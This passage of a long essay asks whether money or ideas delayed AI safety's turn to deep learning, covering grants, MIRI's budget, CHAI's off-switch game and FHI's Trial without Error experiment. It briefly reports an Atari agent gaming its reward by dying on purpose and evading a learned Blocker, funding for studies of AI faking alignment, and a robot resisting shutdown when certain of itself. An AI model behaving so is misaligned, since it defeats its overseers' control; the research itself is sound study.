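The fairest comparison would be between projects that narrowly won funding and proposals that narrowly missed it, since the two groups would be nearly similar. About eight of the 37 funded projects were below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, though the institute might have kept some of them by trimming other grants. With eight projects, however, one researcher's change of direction would move the result by 12.5 percentage points, and the institute has not published the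 rejected proposals.

### Fellowships for doctoral students

Open Philanthropy began funding doctoral students in machine learning in 2018. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* announcements and Good Ventures' page of the same name for 2022 give the size of each class. Good Ventures is the foundation that created Open Philanthropy with GiveWell.

| Class | Fellows | Amount over five years | Applicants | Source |
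|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | more than 180 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | more than 175 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | more than 380 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | 397 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | not given | Good Ventures |

The total is 40 fellows and about $8.7 million, or 41 fellows and $9 million if Good Ventures is right that the 2021 class had five members and cost $1.3 million.

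The timing test cannot separate the two explanations for the first class, because all seven members already worked in machine learning or a neighbouring field. They fall in the second row of the test, where both explanations predict that researchers will continue their existing work. Chris Maddison had been a founding member of the AlphaGo project, and Noam Brown had built the first program to beat top players at no-limit poker. Ruth Fong was studying what deep networks represent internally, Felix Berkenkamp was working on robots that learn safely, and Raghunathan was trying to make machine learning provably reliable against adversaries.

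Their later work fits that expectation where it is easy to trace. Brown published another poker program, for six players, in 2019. Fong later received a grant as a researcher at Princeton to study interpretability, or what goes on inside neural networks. Open Philanthropy linked to the fellows' websites instead of listing their papers, so a full test would mean going through 40 publication records. It would also need the records of the hundreds of students Open Philanthropy turned down.

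Open Philanthropy chose fellows partly for their interest in making AI's long-term impact a central focus of their research, so their later safety papers may be due to an interest that came before the money. The fellowship could also have influenced their ideas. It brought fellows together once or twice a year, and Open Philanthropy offered them reading lists on AI alignment that it said over-represented deep learning papers. But Open Philanthropy expected fellows to find relevant work very different from what it had listed.

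The number of applicants roughly doubled between the 2019 and 2020 fellowship classes, while the total amount awarded hardly changed. This suggests that interest was growing for some reason other than more funding, although some students may simply have wanted a good fellowship, and better publicity could also have increased applications.

Large numbers of rejected applicants don't prove that money was short, because some applicants would do weak work or relabel their existing projects. About eight researchers applied for every grant in 2015. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, recently received more than 800 applications for 60 alignment grants, about 13 for each. In 2015 Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the Future of Life Institute's poll of reviewers had led it to expect. The number of good proposals that went unfunded would be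 better evidence of a shortage, but funders rarely publish it.

### The 2021 request for deep learning projects

By late 2021 Open Philanthropy was asking for exactly the kind of work whose absence needs explaining. It invited proposals for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems, and concentrated on the possibility that people would build advanced AI out of large neural networks. Researchers could ask for up to $1 million over two years to work on:

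- measuring and forecasting risks, such as systems that learn to game their rewards;
- improving human feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge;
- interpretability;
- making AI systems truthful and honest without making them less useful.

Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients of an April 2022 award totaling $16,604,737. If that list is complete, the average was about $690,000, or nearly $350,000 a year over two years. That is almost six times the $60,000 a year typical of the 2015 projects, and enough to hire several people.

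Most recipients were already established in machine learning or language processing, such as Samuel Bowman at New York University and Dan Klein at Berkeley, and didn't need a grant to start using neural networks. The request required deep learning, so any papers they wrote with the money would automatically pass the timing test. A better outcome to measure would be whether they kept working on alignment after the grants began to run out in about 2024. Recipients had to send Open Philanthropy a progress report every six months, and those reports would show whether the work was new. However, ChatGPT came out seven months after the award and gave language researchers a reason to look at these problems whether or not they had a grant.

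Michael Wellman, an economist of AI systems at the University of Michigan, received grants from both the 2015 and the 2021 programs. The first, in 2015, gave him $200,000 to study how automated traders could destabilize financial markets. The second, in 2022, funded work on measuring and forecasting risks from deep learning systems. His work seems to have followed what funders asked for, which favours the resource explanation if "resources" includes money with conditions attached. However, most AI research moved to deep learning in the nearly seven years between the grants.

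When it issued the request, Open Philanthropy had been paying for safety research for six years, but it still thought it had to describe this kind of work and advertise for it. Money alone had evidently not produced as much of it as the funder wanted. One could reply that offering $1 million is an odd response to a problem that money can't solve, and that earlier funding had been too small or had gone to other things.

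The program's details suggest that Open Philanthropy thought researchers lacked several things at once. It offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger language models, which addresses a shortage of resources. It also set out its view of how advanced AI could go wrong, because it thought researchers who understood that view would do better work. Applicants had to explain how their results would help prevent such failures, and Open Philanthropy promised to examine those explanations critically, a sensible precaution against relabelling existing work as safety research. Because the program supplied money, ideas and model access together, we can't tell from it which of them researchers had lacked.

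Later funding kept this form. In 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas it had defined in advance, including experiments on AI systems that pretend to share their makers' aims. An increase in deep learning work after such a call for proposals would mainly show that researchers apply for the money on offer.

### Krueger's claim that usefulness mattered more

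David Krueger, a machine learning professor who did early work on training systems with learned rewards, offered a different explanation in 2026. He argued that most AI researchers who took up alignment did so because its methods proved useful for large language models, and that few were moved by curiosity or fear of extinction. GPT-3 could do far more than an ordinary user could get out of it, so making a model do what people asked became a practical problem with commercial value. He dated the surge of interest to 2020.

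If he is right, work on alignment should have grown at about the same rate among researchers with and without safety grants. Growth should also have followed the progress of language models more closely than the size of grants. The fellowship figures partly fit this, since the amount awarded was flat in 2020 and fell in 2021, just as the surge he describes was under way. But the number of applicants jumped slightly too early to fit his account. Open Philanthropy announced the 2020 class in May of that year, so those students had applied before OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Either interest was already rising for other reasons or the smaller language models of 2019 had begun to attract people.

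Krueger's account is a recollection, and he didn't count papers to support it. He was also one of the 24 grant recipients under the 2021 request, so he isn't independent of the grant system. His view is more interesting because of this, as a grantee might be expected to give grants more credit than he does.

Usefulness is also partly connected to money and ideas. Once alignment methods improved products, companies had a reason to hire people who knew them, so usefulness could attract researchers through salaries and computing budgets much larger than any grant. It also let a language researcher in 2021 work on getting a model to follow instructions without accepting any argument about paperclip-making machines. By Krueger's account, most of the newcomers weren't seriously concerned with the risk of extinction.

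He also remembers a period when students wanted to work on alignment but their professors told them it was a waste of time. A fellowship that paid a student's costs for five years might have helped, because the student would have depended less on a sceptical supervisor's grants. The two causes would then have interacted, since the money would have mattered because of what the supervisor believed.

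His claim is mainly about mainstream machine learning researchers after 2020, while the late turn involved a much smaller group before 2017. His claim weakens the case that the later grants caused the growth that followed them, but it can't explain why MIRI was proving theorems in 2013.

The directions in the 2021 request offer a way to test whether usefulness was the main attraction. Better human feedback and more truthful answers make a language model easier to sell, while the commercial value of interpretability and risk forecasting was less obvious at the time. Fifteen of the 24 recipients worked in the first two areas and eight in the other two, but that split depends on Open Philanthropy's choices as well as the applicants'. A count of papers by researchers who never received a safety grant would be more informative. If usefulness mattered most, those papers should be concentrated in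 human feedback and truthfulness.

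## Natural experiments and MIRI's rising budget, 2016 to 2020

Funders often gave grants to safety researchers who were already moving toward deep learning, so it is hard to tell what the grants changed. A natural experiment, an event that changes one possible cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome, avoids this problem. If a new law or a price boom makes some research groups richer but not similar ones, any later difference between them is probably due to the money.

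The ideal natural experiment for explaining the late turn would use an event between 2012 and 2016 that changed either a group's resources or its picture of AI, but not both. It would also need a similar group that the event didn't affect, to show what would have happened anyway. Nobody seems to have found such an event, though economists have found good ones in other sciences. MIRI's budget grew several-fold after 2016, partly because of a cryptocurrency boom. That boom is the closest AI safety has come to a funding shock, a sudden and datable change in the money available.

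### Losing staff and losing buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwanted scientists from German universities. Some science departments lost many of their staff and others lost nobody. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed some departments' buildings and missed others. Both kinds of loss were largely unrelated to departments' research prospects, so *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) could compare the effects of losing scientists with those of losing buildings.

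Losing 10% of its staff reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Losing star scientists reduced output the most.

If this holds for AI safety, a shortage of staff would have slowed the field more than a shortage of machines, at least while experiments were small enough to run on a couple of graphics processors. It may not hold for later years, since modern research depends much more on expensive equipment than German chemistry did in the 1930s.

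Staff losses are also hard to use for separating framing from resources, because a department that lost its leading theorist lost both a worker and that person's way of thinking about physics. Waldinger could measure what people are worth to a department without separating their skills from their ideas, but a historian of the late turn to deep learning has to separate them, because an engineer who joined a safety group in 2013 would have brought both.

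### The price of changing a scientist's topic

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied the direction of research more directly by estimating how much money it takes to make scientists change what they work on. He used competitions in which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, sets aside $2 million to $3 million for work on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.

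In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) first tested whether winning a grant has any effect. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the agency wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

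Myers then looked at who applied. Scientists had to weigh the money on offer against the distance between the new topic and their earlier work, so their choices revealed how they traded one against the other. To accept a 30% change in their research, which was common in the data, scientists would expect roughly $4 million, much more than any common NIH grant. In an earlier version of the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered small in practice, took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply a starting level of about $333,000 a year.

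The distance between a scientist's work and the topic also mattered far more than money in the raw figures. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the closest 1% of scientists had about 100 times the effect on applying of being at the 80th percentile.

By this standard, the safety grants of 2015, typically around $60,000 a year, were unlikely to get a logician to start training neural networks. Even the $350,000 a year that recipients averaged under Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals falls well short of an extra $1 million. The comparison is rough, because a medical laboratory costs more to redirect than one person with a laptop. But it means that recipients who kept to their old subjects were behaving much like scientists in other fields, most of whom had no theory of superintelligence discouraging them from switching.

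Myers's estimates also put a price on changing direction, which helps with the problem that framing has no unit of measurement. But that price combines several things. A theorist might want $4 million because retraining is slow, new staff are expensive, or the new topic seems pointless. The first two reasons belong to the resource explanation and the third to the framing explanation, and the theorist's decision not to apply doesn't show which reason was responsible.

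Myers knew of no grant that paid scientists simply to change their laboratory's focus. The 2018 grant for stipends at MIRI came close, but it was meant for programmers rather than established professors.

### What happens after a leader dies

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this on 452 eminent US life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. A death changes who leads a subfield and is usually unrelated to how promising the subfield is.

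The economists used a program that groups papers by content to find the narrow subfields in which each scientist had worked. They compared 3,076 subfields whose star scientist had died with 31,142 similar ones whose star was still alive. Before the deaths, publication had followed similar trends in both groups.

After a death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison group suggested they would have. Scientists who had never written a paper with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years the outsiders' gains had made up for the co-authors' losses. The increase was concentrated in papers that other scientists went on to cite heavily:

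| Paper's rank by later citations | Change in outsiders' papers |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The outsiders worked on the subfield's main questions, but they drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. All the growth came from papers that cited no work from the subfield.

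About half of the scientists died after a long illness and could have used the time to choose successors. The main results held for these deaths and for the 185 sudden ones.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. Resources mattered somewhat, since fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's former co-authors sat on grant committees, though this estimate is imprecise. The newcomers published no more papers overall and won no more grants than before, so they had moved their effort from other subjects.

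This is good evidence that leading figures can hold back new ideas in a field even when money isn't short, which makes the framing explanation more believable in general. Whether it applies to AI safety is less clear. The field's founders were alive and active in 2016, when researchers from Google and OpenAI entered with new methods. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with very small research teams, such as pure mathematics, and MIRI was more like such a field than like a medical school.

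### MIRI's first windfall and its second agenda

MIRI had a small funding shock in 2013, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb made a large donation. It must have been worth more than $300,000, because in August 2016 MIRI ranked Blake Borgeson's $300,000 gift as its second largest, behind McCaleb's. McCaleb donated the year after AlexNet, and MIRI could have used the money to pay an engineer or two for a year.

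MIRI also announced in 2013 that it would do less outreach and more research. In an online question session in October 2016, it listed the people it had added since, two in 2014 and four in 2015, all of whom could work on theory (MIRI, 2016). One gift without a comparison group can't prove much, and MIRI may have decided to do more research before it received the money. But this is the only evidence of its kind from the years of the delay, and it favours framing.

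In 2016 MIRI announced a second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which would take about half its research effort, alongside agent foundations. Jessica Taylor led it, and Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch worked on it; all three were 2015 recruits. The agenda assumed that highly capable AI would be similar in kind to the machine learning systems of the day. However, its goal was still to develop formal models and theoretical tools, so it changed MIRI's assumptions about AI more than its methods.

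Taylor wrote that machine learning systems are easy to think about because they are concrete, and that she would find it hard to think about aligning AI without considering how people might train a learning system with feedback. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, saw her agenda as a natural consequence of bringing in researchers with their own views, not as a change of strategy. So a change in staff had changed the ideas at MIRI, and the donors who paid for the staff had expected more of the old work.

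By then MIRI wanted to hire machine learning people. Its next two researchers were going to work on agent foundations, but Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, hoped the couple of hires after them would work on the machine learning agenda. MIRI planned to expand the team to between 13 and 17. In August, though, it had been advertising for a type theorist, a specialist in a branch of logic that helps people prove programs correct. Taylor described the ideal recruit as someone who could turn parts of a thorny philosophical problem into mathematics.

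Money was an obstacle to hiring that autumn. MIRI's fundraiser had fallen short, and in its November newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute republished, it wrote that it needed another $160,000 to go ahead with its plans for 2017. It said it was in a good position to expand its research staff and try out several candidates, but would do so only if it felt confident about its funding for the next few years. The newsletter was an appeal to donors, so it probably made the need sound as pressing as possible, but the claim is believable because salaries have to be paid for years and one good fundraiser doesn't secure that money.

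### A change of plan before the big gifts

Donors rallied at the end of 2016. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the institute raised $2.29 million that year, up from $1.58 million in 2015. The 2016 total exceeded its $1.75 million budget by $540,000, which would have covered about three months of planned 2017 spending.

In the same April 2017 update, MIRI reported that its senior staff now thought advanced AI might come sooner than they had believed. They pointed to AlphaGo as a sign that existing methods ran into surprisingly few obstacles when scaled up. They also put more weight on futures in which advanced AI had much in common with the machine learning of the time.

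MIRI's main plan was to explore some new and very preliminary directions in private, at least until late 2017, although this background might suggest that it would start training neural networks. It kept the work private partly because it feared that publishing might speed up AI. It also said that it was hiring software engineers to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning, and it was working with DeepMind on a research project. The two research fellows it had just hired, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff, were both familiar with the older theoretical work.

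Soares also scored the institute's progress each year, from 1 for limited to 5 for sizable. MIRI classified most of Taylor's agenda under the last two rows of this table:

| Research area | 2016, expected | 2016, achieved | 2017, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning under logical uncertainty, and learning from inside an environment | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a smarter successor | 1 | 4 | 1 |
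| Tolerating errors, including the off-switch problem | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Giving a machine the right values | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The scores for 2017 cover only work that MIRI meant to make public, which partly explains why they are so low. The 2016 scores are a manager's opinion of his own institute, and the new agenda had existed for only part of the year. But they are evidence of how the work looked to the person deciding where to assign staff. The older work had met or beaten his expectations, and the areas closest to machine learning had disappointed him.

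By the summer of 2017 Taylor and LaVictoire had left MIRI, and the institute did little further work on their agenda. Taylor said she had found it hard to make progress on its problems. If that was the reason, a bigger budget might not have kept the work going. But the agenda's dependence on Taylor and LaVictoire also suggests that MIRI had few suitable people, so the episode fits either explanation.

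### The money arrives

On 30 May 2017, a month after the strategy update, an anonymous investor gave MIRI about $1.01 million in ether, the Ethereum network's currency. That winter Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, gave roughly $760,000 more. Open Philanthropy later made larger grants, despite its earlier reservations.

MIRI has published detailed budgets only for some years, so the later figures are approximate:

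| Year | Budget or spending | Large gifts and grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.65 million | |
| 2016 | $1.75 million | $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, $300,000 from Borgeson |
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5 million planned | $1.01 million in ether, $3.75 million over three years from Open Philanthropy |
| 2018 | more than $3 million | Buterin's gift, received around the start of the year |
| 2019 | more than $5 million | more than $2 million over two years from Open Philanthropy |
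| 2020 | more than $6 million planned | $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy and Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur |

Spending therefore roughly tripled between 2016 and 2019. MIRI was now confident about its funding for the next few years, which was the condition it had set in November 2016.

MIRI hired engineers, but one of the new research directions Soares described in late 2018 was a search for new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to the way people train neural networks. MIRI hoped people would be able to understand the resulting systems from the start. One prominent recruit was Edward Kmett, known for his work on Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like mathematics but rarely used to train neural networks. MIRI kept most of the results private by default.

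In December 2020 MIRI announced that these research directions had largely failed. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in them to continue them as the main effort, and the institute wasn't sure what to do next.

### Two readings of MIRI's spending

This history is easy to read as evidence for framing. MIRI received far more money than before and hired programmers with it, but used them to look for an alternative to deep learning. Resources were no longer the obvious limit, yet MIRI still did not turn to ordinary neural networks. The order of events strengthens this reading. MIRI put about half its effort into machine learning in 2016, when it was short of money, and very little in 2018, when it wasn't. It had also planned its private research before the first big gift, so the money seems to have funded a direction MIRI had already chosen.

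In the earlier example with invented numbers, this is like a group that keeps its framing, gains resources, and still has a low chance of running experiments. The result doesn't show that framing alone explained the delay, because MIRI could have changed its ideas in 2013 and still failed to run experiments for lack of an engineer.

On the resource reading, MIRI's money may have arrived too late to compete for staff whom everyone else was also trying to hire. In February 2017 MIRI quoted a report in MIT Technology Review that machine learning experts were in short supply and companies had to pay a premium for them. OpenAI's tax filings show that it paid Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, more than $1.9 million in 2016, which was more than MIRI's whole budget that year. Few engineers were paid nearly that much, but a researcher who wanted to make neural networks safe could by then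 do it at OpenAI or DeepMind, with better colleagues for the purpose and far more computing power.

That would explain a shortage of machine learning researchers at MIRI. It doesn't explain well what MIRI asked its engineers to do, since people who can write difficult software in Haskell can usually learn to train a small neural network.

A better objection to the framing reading is that MIRI wanted to do work that others would not. It wrote in 2016 that it focused on the parts of the problem that fitted least well with the incentives of universities and companies. Once companies were running experiments on neural networks, a small institute could sensibly leave that work to them, whatever its picture of AI. MIRI's choices in 2018 are therefore weaker evidence about 2013, when almost nobody was doing such experiments.

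MIRI's secrecy makes both readings hard to test. Soares had described some experimental work, and some of it may have used neural networks. Outsiders can count MIRI's public papers but can't see how it spent most of its budget. Its public record would look much the same whether it had run a hundred small experiments or none. Only internal documents or former employees could settle this, and researchers have little reason to publish notes from a project they have just said failed.

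### How independent the windfall was

Ether cost about $8 at the start of 2017 and roughly $230 on the day of the anonymous gift. The donated coins would have been worth about $35,000 at the start of the year. MIRI's views on utility maximizers did not affect the price of ether, so the size and timing of the gift were largely a matter of luck.

The cryptocurrency boom did not fund research groups at random. MIRI's donors had mostly read its arguments and agreed with at least some of them, and the community around LessWrong had taken an early interest in cryptocurrency. The boom therefore enriched some people who already liked MIRI's ideas. It gave no comparable help to a group that wanted to test neural networks but had no supporters who held ether.

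Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian compares safety groups with and without cryptocurrency donors between 2016 and 2019.

| | Groups with cryptocurrency donors | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in yearly budget | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Rise in share of papers on deep networks | 5 points | 11 points |

The usual estimate divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in money:

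Effect per $1 million = (5 − 11) / (2 − 0.5) = −4 points

Taken literally, the calculation implies that every extra million drove groups away from deep learning. More likely, the groups with cryptocurrency donors were mostly theorists, who would have turned to deep learning more slowly than the others whatever their budget. The price boom was random, but who benefited from it was not, so the calculation mixes the effect of money with the effect of shared ideas.

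Donors who shared MIRI's ideas had little reason to attach conditions or push it toward other work, unlike the funder that in 2021 paid only for projects on deep learning. How MIRI used their money is therefore a fair indication of what it wanted to do, given the staff it could get. We can use this to judge how much extra money mattered to one group that kept its old picture of AI, and only after 2016, but not what the same money would have done for people who pictured AI differently.

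Open Philanthropy's later grants are less useful for this purpose, because they depended on its opinion of MIRI's ideas from the beginning.

### Grant competitions as natural experiments

Comparing the narrow winners and narrow losers of a grant competition is also a natural experiment, because luck and a few reviewer points decide who gets funded. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Myers used a version of it to compare equally good proposals that faced different budgets.

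The method needs many more cases than AI safety had. Suppose that 30% of narrowly rejected researchers take up deep learning within three years, and 50% of those who narrowly win. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, a historian would need this many people on each side:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

The 2015 competition had only about eight funded projects near the cutoff. Adding the later fellowships to the sample wouldn't help much, because the fellows were already machine learning students.

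The method also leaves out the people who matter most, because it measures a grant's effect only on applicants who almost missed getting one. A theorist who thought neural networks were irrelevant would not have applied for money to study them, so the method cannot show what would have persuaded them. Newer competitions with hundreds of applicants, such as the British government's alignment grants, are big enough for the method, but they come a decade too late to help explain the delay, since nearly everyone who applies now uses deep learning.

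### Free software as a shock to everyone

In November 2015 Google released TensorFlow, its software for building and training neural networks, free of charge. Researchers no longer had to write the difficult code that computes how each weight should change, so small groups could do more. Google's reasons had little to do with AI safety, and the release didn't change anyone's theory of superintelligence. In that respect it is a cleaner natural experiment than MIRI's windfall, because a group didn't need sympathetic donors to download the software.

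The dates also seem to fit the resource explanation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out seven months after the release, and the experiment on learning from human preferences came a year after that. But AlphaGo's win came four months after the release, and either event could have produced the same burst of interest. *Concrete Problems* also reported no new experiments, so writing it hardly required new software.

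TensorFlow became available to everyone at the same time in 2015, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. A historian could instead compare groups that it should have helped by different amounts. A university laboratory with good programmers gained some convenience, whereas a group of philosophers with one capable student became able to run experiments at all. If a lack of engineers had held groups like the philosophers back, they should have caught up with the laboratories after the release. Testing this would require yearly counts of each group's experiments from well before 2015, but the most careful database of safety papers has thorough coverage only from 2016.

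Free tools for neural networks also existed before TensorFlow. Theano from Montreal and Caffe from Berkeley were available by 2013, and most computer vision researchers had switched to deep networks before TensorFlow's release. Better software made the work easier, but people who wanted to do it were already doing it.

MIRI's behaviour after TensorFlow's release is a small test of the framing and resources explanations. In August 2016, nine months after TensorFlow became free to download, MIRI was planning formal models of machine learning systems rather than experiments on them. In April 2017 it was still looking for engineers who could test its ideas in software. The tools were free by then, but MIRI still lacked people to use them, and it had started looking for those people only after it changed its mind about what AI would be like.

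## Comparing groups with different ideas and different resources

MIRI kept its old view of AI, so testing the effect of ideas requires comparing MIRI with other groups. Several organizations and a few independent writers worried about advanced AI in the same years, and they differed in both ideas and budgets.

### Four combinations of ideas and resources

The comparison needs pairs of groups that match on one factor and differ on the other. If two rich groups pictured AI differently and one began experiments on neural networks much earlier, money can't explain the gap. If two groups pictured AI the same way and only the richer one ran experiments, their ideas can't explain the difference. In the tables below, "trained-network picture" means picturing advanced AI as a neural network whose aims come from its training.

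| Picture of AI | Resources | If framing caused the delay | If resources caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximizer | Modest | Late | Late |
| Utility maximizer | Ample | Late | Early |
| Trained network | Modest | Early | Late |
| Trained network | Ample | Early | Early |

The two explanations make different predictions only for groups that have one advantage but not the other. The next table classifies five organizations and one writer by these advantages and gives the date of each one's first published safety experiment on a deep network.

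| | Modest resources | Ample resources |
|---|---|---|
| Utility-maximizer framing | MIRI: none in public by 2020; Future of Humanity Institute: July 2017 | Center for Human-Compatible AI: February 2018 |
| Trained-network picture | Jacob Cannell: none | OpenAI: June 2017; DeepMind: June 2017 |

Almost every entry is open to argument, and the argument matters because there are so few of them.

### OpenAI and DeepMind

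OpenAI and DeepMind had engineers whose job was training neural networks, plenty of processors, and some colleagues who took the risks of advanced AI seriously. They have the same date because they jointly published the paper on learning from human preferences. OpenAI was 18 months old when the paper appeared. Counting informal demonstrations might make OpenAI's date a few months earlier.

DeepMind took much longer. It had trained networks to play Atari games in 2013, and its co-founder Shane Legg had moved in the same circles as the early safety theorists. Yet it published no safety experiment on a neural network for about the next three and a half years. Its researcher Laurent Orseau co-wrote a paper on interrupting reinforcement learners in 2016, but it was theoretical.

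DeepMind was the only group in 2013 with the engineers, the machines and a founder interested in AI safety, so it is the best evidence from the years of the delay that resources weren't enough. A rich company can still have a poorly funded safety team. DeepMind's engineers had other work to do. Its processors were no more use to the field than anyone else's until the company paid people to study safety, but the decision whether to pay them depended partly on ideas.

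### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

The most informative groups are those that had both money and a utility-based theory, because the framing and resources explanations make opposite predictions about them. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley was one such group, and it left good records.

*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) announced Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CHAI of $5,555,550 over five years on 29 August 2016. Stuart Russell, its leader, thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. According to Open Philanthropy, he already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but would not have announced a centre without substantial new money. By 2020 CHAI had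 about 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years.

The centre's theory came from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which appeared two months before the grant. The paper describes a game, later called an assistance game, between a person and a robot. Both are rewarded according to what the person wants, which the robot has to learn from the person's behaviour. Earlier methods assumed that the person acts as if nobody were watching, whereas an assistance game gives the person a reason to teach the robot and the robot a reason to ask what the person wants.

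This gives a new answer to the old off-switch problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of costing the owner 10. Let *U* be the plan's true value to the owner:

- Going ahead is worth the average of *U*, which is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for the owner's decision is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because an owner who knows what they want will allow the good plan and stop the bad one.

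The robot does best by letting its owner control the off switch, without anyone having to choose a utility for being switched off. This result depends on the robot being unsure whether its plan is good. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by waiting for the owner's decision, and an owner who sometimes makes mistakes would give it a reason to avoid the switch. Russell (2020), in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, accepts that the solution is only partial, because a robot that wrongly believes it knows its owner's preferences perfectly can still resist.

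A person can do all of this on paper. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) also still describes the robot as maximizing "an uncertain and unobserved reward signal". The topics in the grant write-up, such as the structure of human values and the properties of ideal value systems, didn't particularly call for neural networks either. So CHAI belongs with the maximizer framing, and if framing held researchers back, CHAI should have been slow to turn to deep learning despite its money.

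Whether it was slow depends on which paper we count. CHAI's publication list offers at least three candidates:

| Candidate | First appeared | Months after the grant | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting human demonstrations to train a robot's deep network | October 2016 | 1 | Too soon for the grant to have caused it, and mostly about efficient training |
| Deep reinforcement learning that shares control with a person | February 2018 | 17 | Close to ordinary robotics |
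| Attacking deep reinforcement learning systems with an adversary | May 2019 | 33 | None, but late |

The 2019 paper is the clearest case of safety research because it exposed a serious failure in networks that had seemed robust in other tests. Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding investigators, co-wrote the 2016 paper, so the centre had someone who worked with deep networks from the start and can't have been waiting for a grant to find one.

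CHAI's central theory moved more slowly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made it possible to solve larger assistance games, including one about cooking, but reported being "still far from" dealing with the complexity of the real world. The paper appeared almost two years after the grant, in a department with many people who could train neural networks. The same year, Dragan and two colleagues published experiments with deep reinforcement learning.

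Her name is on both the founding theory and the experiments. Her utility-based theory evidently didn't stop her from training neural networks, though it may have influenced which problems she thought needed them. The experiments didn't replace the theory either, since CHAI (2022) still gave its aim as "provably beneficial systems". The centre's record gives each explanation some support. Work on the theory stayed theoretical for years after the money came, as the framing explanation predicts, but the centre as a whole was running experiments within 17 months, as the resource explanation predicts.

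### An experiment at the Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford had far fewer staff and computers than an AI company. A month after the human-preferences paper, three researchers at Oxford and one at Stanford published *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), an experiment on how a system can learn by trial and error when some errors are unacceptable.

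The researchers used three Atari games and chose one outcome in each to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers, and in Road Runner it was dying on the first level. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the system chose a catastrophic move, the person blocked it, substituted a safe move and gave the system a penalty. They then trained another neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

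In Pong and Space Invaders the systems learned to play well without a single catastrophe. The researchers also trained comparison systems that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked. These never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong this was because a system that avoided the danger for long enough forgot how bad it was and had to learn again.

The results in Road Runner were worse. A system can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by moving on to the harder second one. An early Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick. But after 16 million frames, the system learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it, and the Blocker failed to recognize the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training examples and trained it again,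 which reduced deaths by a factor of 20 but did not eliminate them.

They also worked out what the method would cost on harder problems. The human time *C* is the time needed to judge one observation, multiplied by the number of observations for every catastrophe (ρ) and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see:

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*

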